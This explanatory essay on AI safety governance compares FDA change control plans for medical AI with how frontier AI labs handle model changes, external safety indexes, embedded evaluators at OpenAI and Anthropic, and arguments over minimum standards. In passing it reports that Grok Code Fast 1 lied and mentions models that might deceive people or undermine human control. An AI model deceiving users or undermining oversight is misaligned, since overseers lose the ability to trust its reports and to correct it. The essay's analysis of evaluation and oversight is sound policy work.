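The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve some changes to manufacturers' AI software in advance. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains that a manufacturer includes a predetermined change control plan in its original marketing application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

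According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact. Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might contain:

- the modification: retraining the software on images from two new kinds of scanner
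- the method: testing it on 1,000 scans it has never seen, and releasing it only if it finds at least 95% of strokes without more false alarms
- the impact: a possible loss of accuracy on older scanners, with a separate test to detect it

If the retrained software found 94% of strokes, the company could not release it under the plan. To have the software look for tumours too, the company would normally need a new application. The FDA's guidance explains when a modification still requires a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

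AI companies could choose a test and a pass mark before they see the result. Under such a plan, xAI would have had to write down an exception for coding models before it learned how often Grok Code Fast 1 lied. The FDA reviews such plans, whereas California lets large AI developers write their own criteria for which changes require a new report.

The comparison has limits, because a general-purpose model has no single intended use. The stroke software has one job, and doctors can check whether its answer was right. Nobody can list everything people will ask of a chatbot, and further training may give it abilities its developer didn't plan. A hospital can't normally rewrite the stroke software's instructions or give it a browser, but developers routinely make such changes to language models. Unlike the stroke software's patients, some chatbot users also try to trick the system into causing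 harm.

Change control plans would suit some of the safeguards around a model better than the model itself. A filter for child abuse images or a system that estimates age has a narrow job and known correct answers, so a company could specify in advance how it will update it and how accurate the new version must be. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the FDA published a draft in August 2024 that also applied this approach to medical devices without AI.

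### What outsiders can learn from public documents

The Midas Project's tracker, Watchtower, records changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. The group found the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex, Deep Think and Grok Code Fast 1 largely by comparing companies' promises with their published results. Anyone can repeat these comparisons, and the companies can't edit the findings. However, public documents may not reveal which weights a company is running, as the Deep Think dispute showed.

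In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published its *AI Safety Index*, which graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Its researchers gathered public documents up to 3 June and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then assigned the grades. Anthropic did best with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

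The Index is better at tracking companies over time than at finding gaps between products. Its section on risk assessment covers what companies did to assess their current flagship models, so a company could get a good grade even if a cheaper model or a partner's product lacked a safeguard. The Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, which someone reading only the latest policies might miss.

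The experts also recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before giving a model to many employees. This was a good recommendation, since the evidence for the Index predates the Hugging Face incident by more than a month. OpenAI has since introduced such a review.

Companies could make such checks easier. Wang and colleagues suggest that a company publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what it did to meet each part. A list of the surfaces where each safeguard runs would also help, as long as it left out details useful to attackers.

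### Evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments, which is hard for an outsider to check from a system card.

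Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in September. In October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to get employee-like access. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations.

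| Evaluator and company | What it may examine | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and extensive non-public information | Its conclusions; Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | No standard for reporting yet |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, over four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
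| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including records of misaligned behaviour | Its findings, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity, to help monitor and debug training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected alignment tests, past transcripts and a handful of models, over six weeks | Findings about released models only, subject to redaction |

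Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use. If it finds that this model deceives people, it can't publish the result. It can give the full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It can also tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. These terms come mainly from the organisations' own announcements and from Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

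Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx criticised the lack of access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and the need for approval to talk to most employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The lack of standards doesn't explain why the access is narrower than Altman promised, but the pilots give outsiders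 more evidence than they had before.

Anthropic's arrangement has already let an evaluator disagree with the company publicly. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

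The public may be unable to check how an evaluator reached its conclusion. In a related assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe which important evidence they affected.

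Payment is another concern, because an evaluator that depends on a company's money has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic pays Accenture, but acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

None of these programmes is mainly about whether safeguards carry over between products. OpenAI's first assessments focus on training and internal use, where the Hugging Face incident began. Accenture could come closest to examining the question, because it helps businesses deploy AI and will test Anthropic's safeguards. An evaluator with this kind of access could compare the company's inventory with its logs and send test messages through every surface. This would probably require much less confidential information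 than studying how the company trains its models.

### The argument over minimum standards

Independent evaluators can check whether a company followed its rules, but this achieves little if the rules are weak. Gallagher argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its Frontier Compliance Framework because the company designed the framework to be easy to comply with. The Midas Project therefore wants someone other than the companies to set minimum standards.

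Gallagher uses accounting as a model. In the United States, the nonprofit Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules that auditors apply to public companies, and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gallagher also points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government would decide what AI regulation should achieve, and licensed private organisations would compete to develop the technical methods.

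Gallagher reports that Dean Ball sees SB 53's lack of fixed standards as arguably a strength, because he thinks AI is changing too fast for them. Ball wants technologists to lead instead. Gallagher accepts that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards, but doesn't think the companies they apply to should write them either. The two still disagree about whether an independent body could keep up with AI.

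Some evidence supports Ball's concern. Astra reached the Critical threshold before OpenAI had updated its own framework. If a company with full access to its models can't revise its rules in time, an outside body may struggle too. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes the related point that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful models might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra wants companies to share their evidence openly first, so that standards can develop from it.

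These are good arguments against writing particular test scores into law, but weaker ones against requiring basic procedures. A rule could require a company to list its surfaces, publish its review triggers, give its safety arguments an expiry date and check that its safeguards are on. Such a rule would not become outdated when a new benchmark appeared, and the company could still choose the tests. To stop the company from complying only on paper, an outside evaluator would need to pick some surfaces at random and test them.
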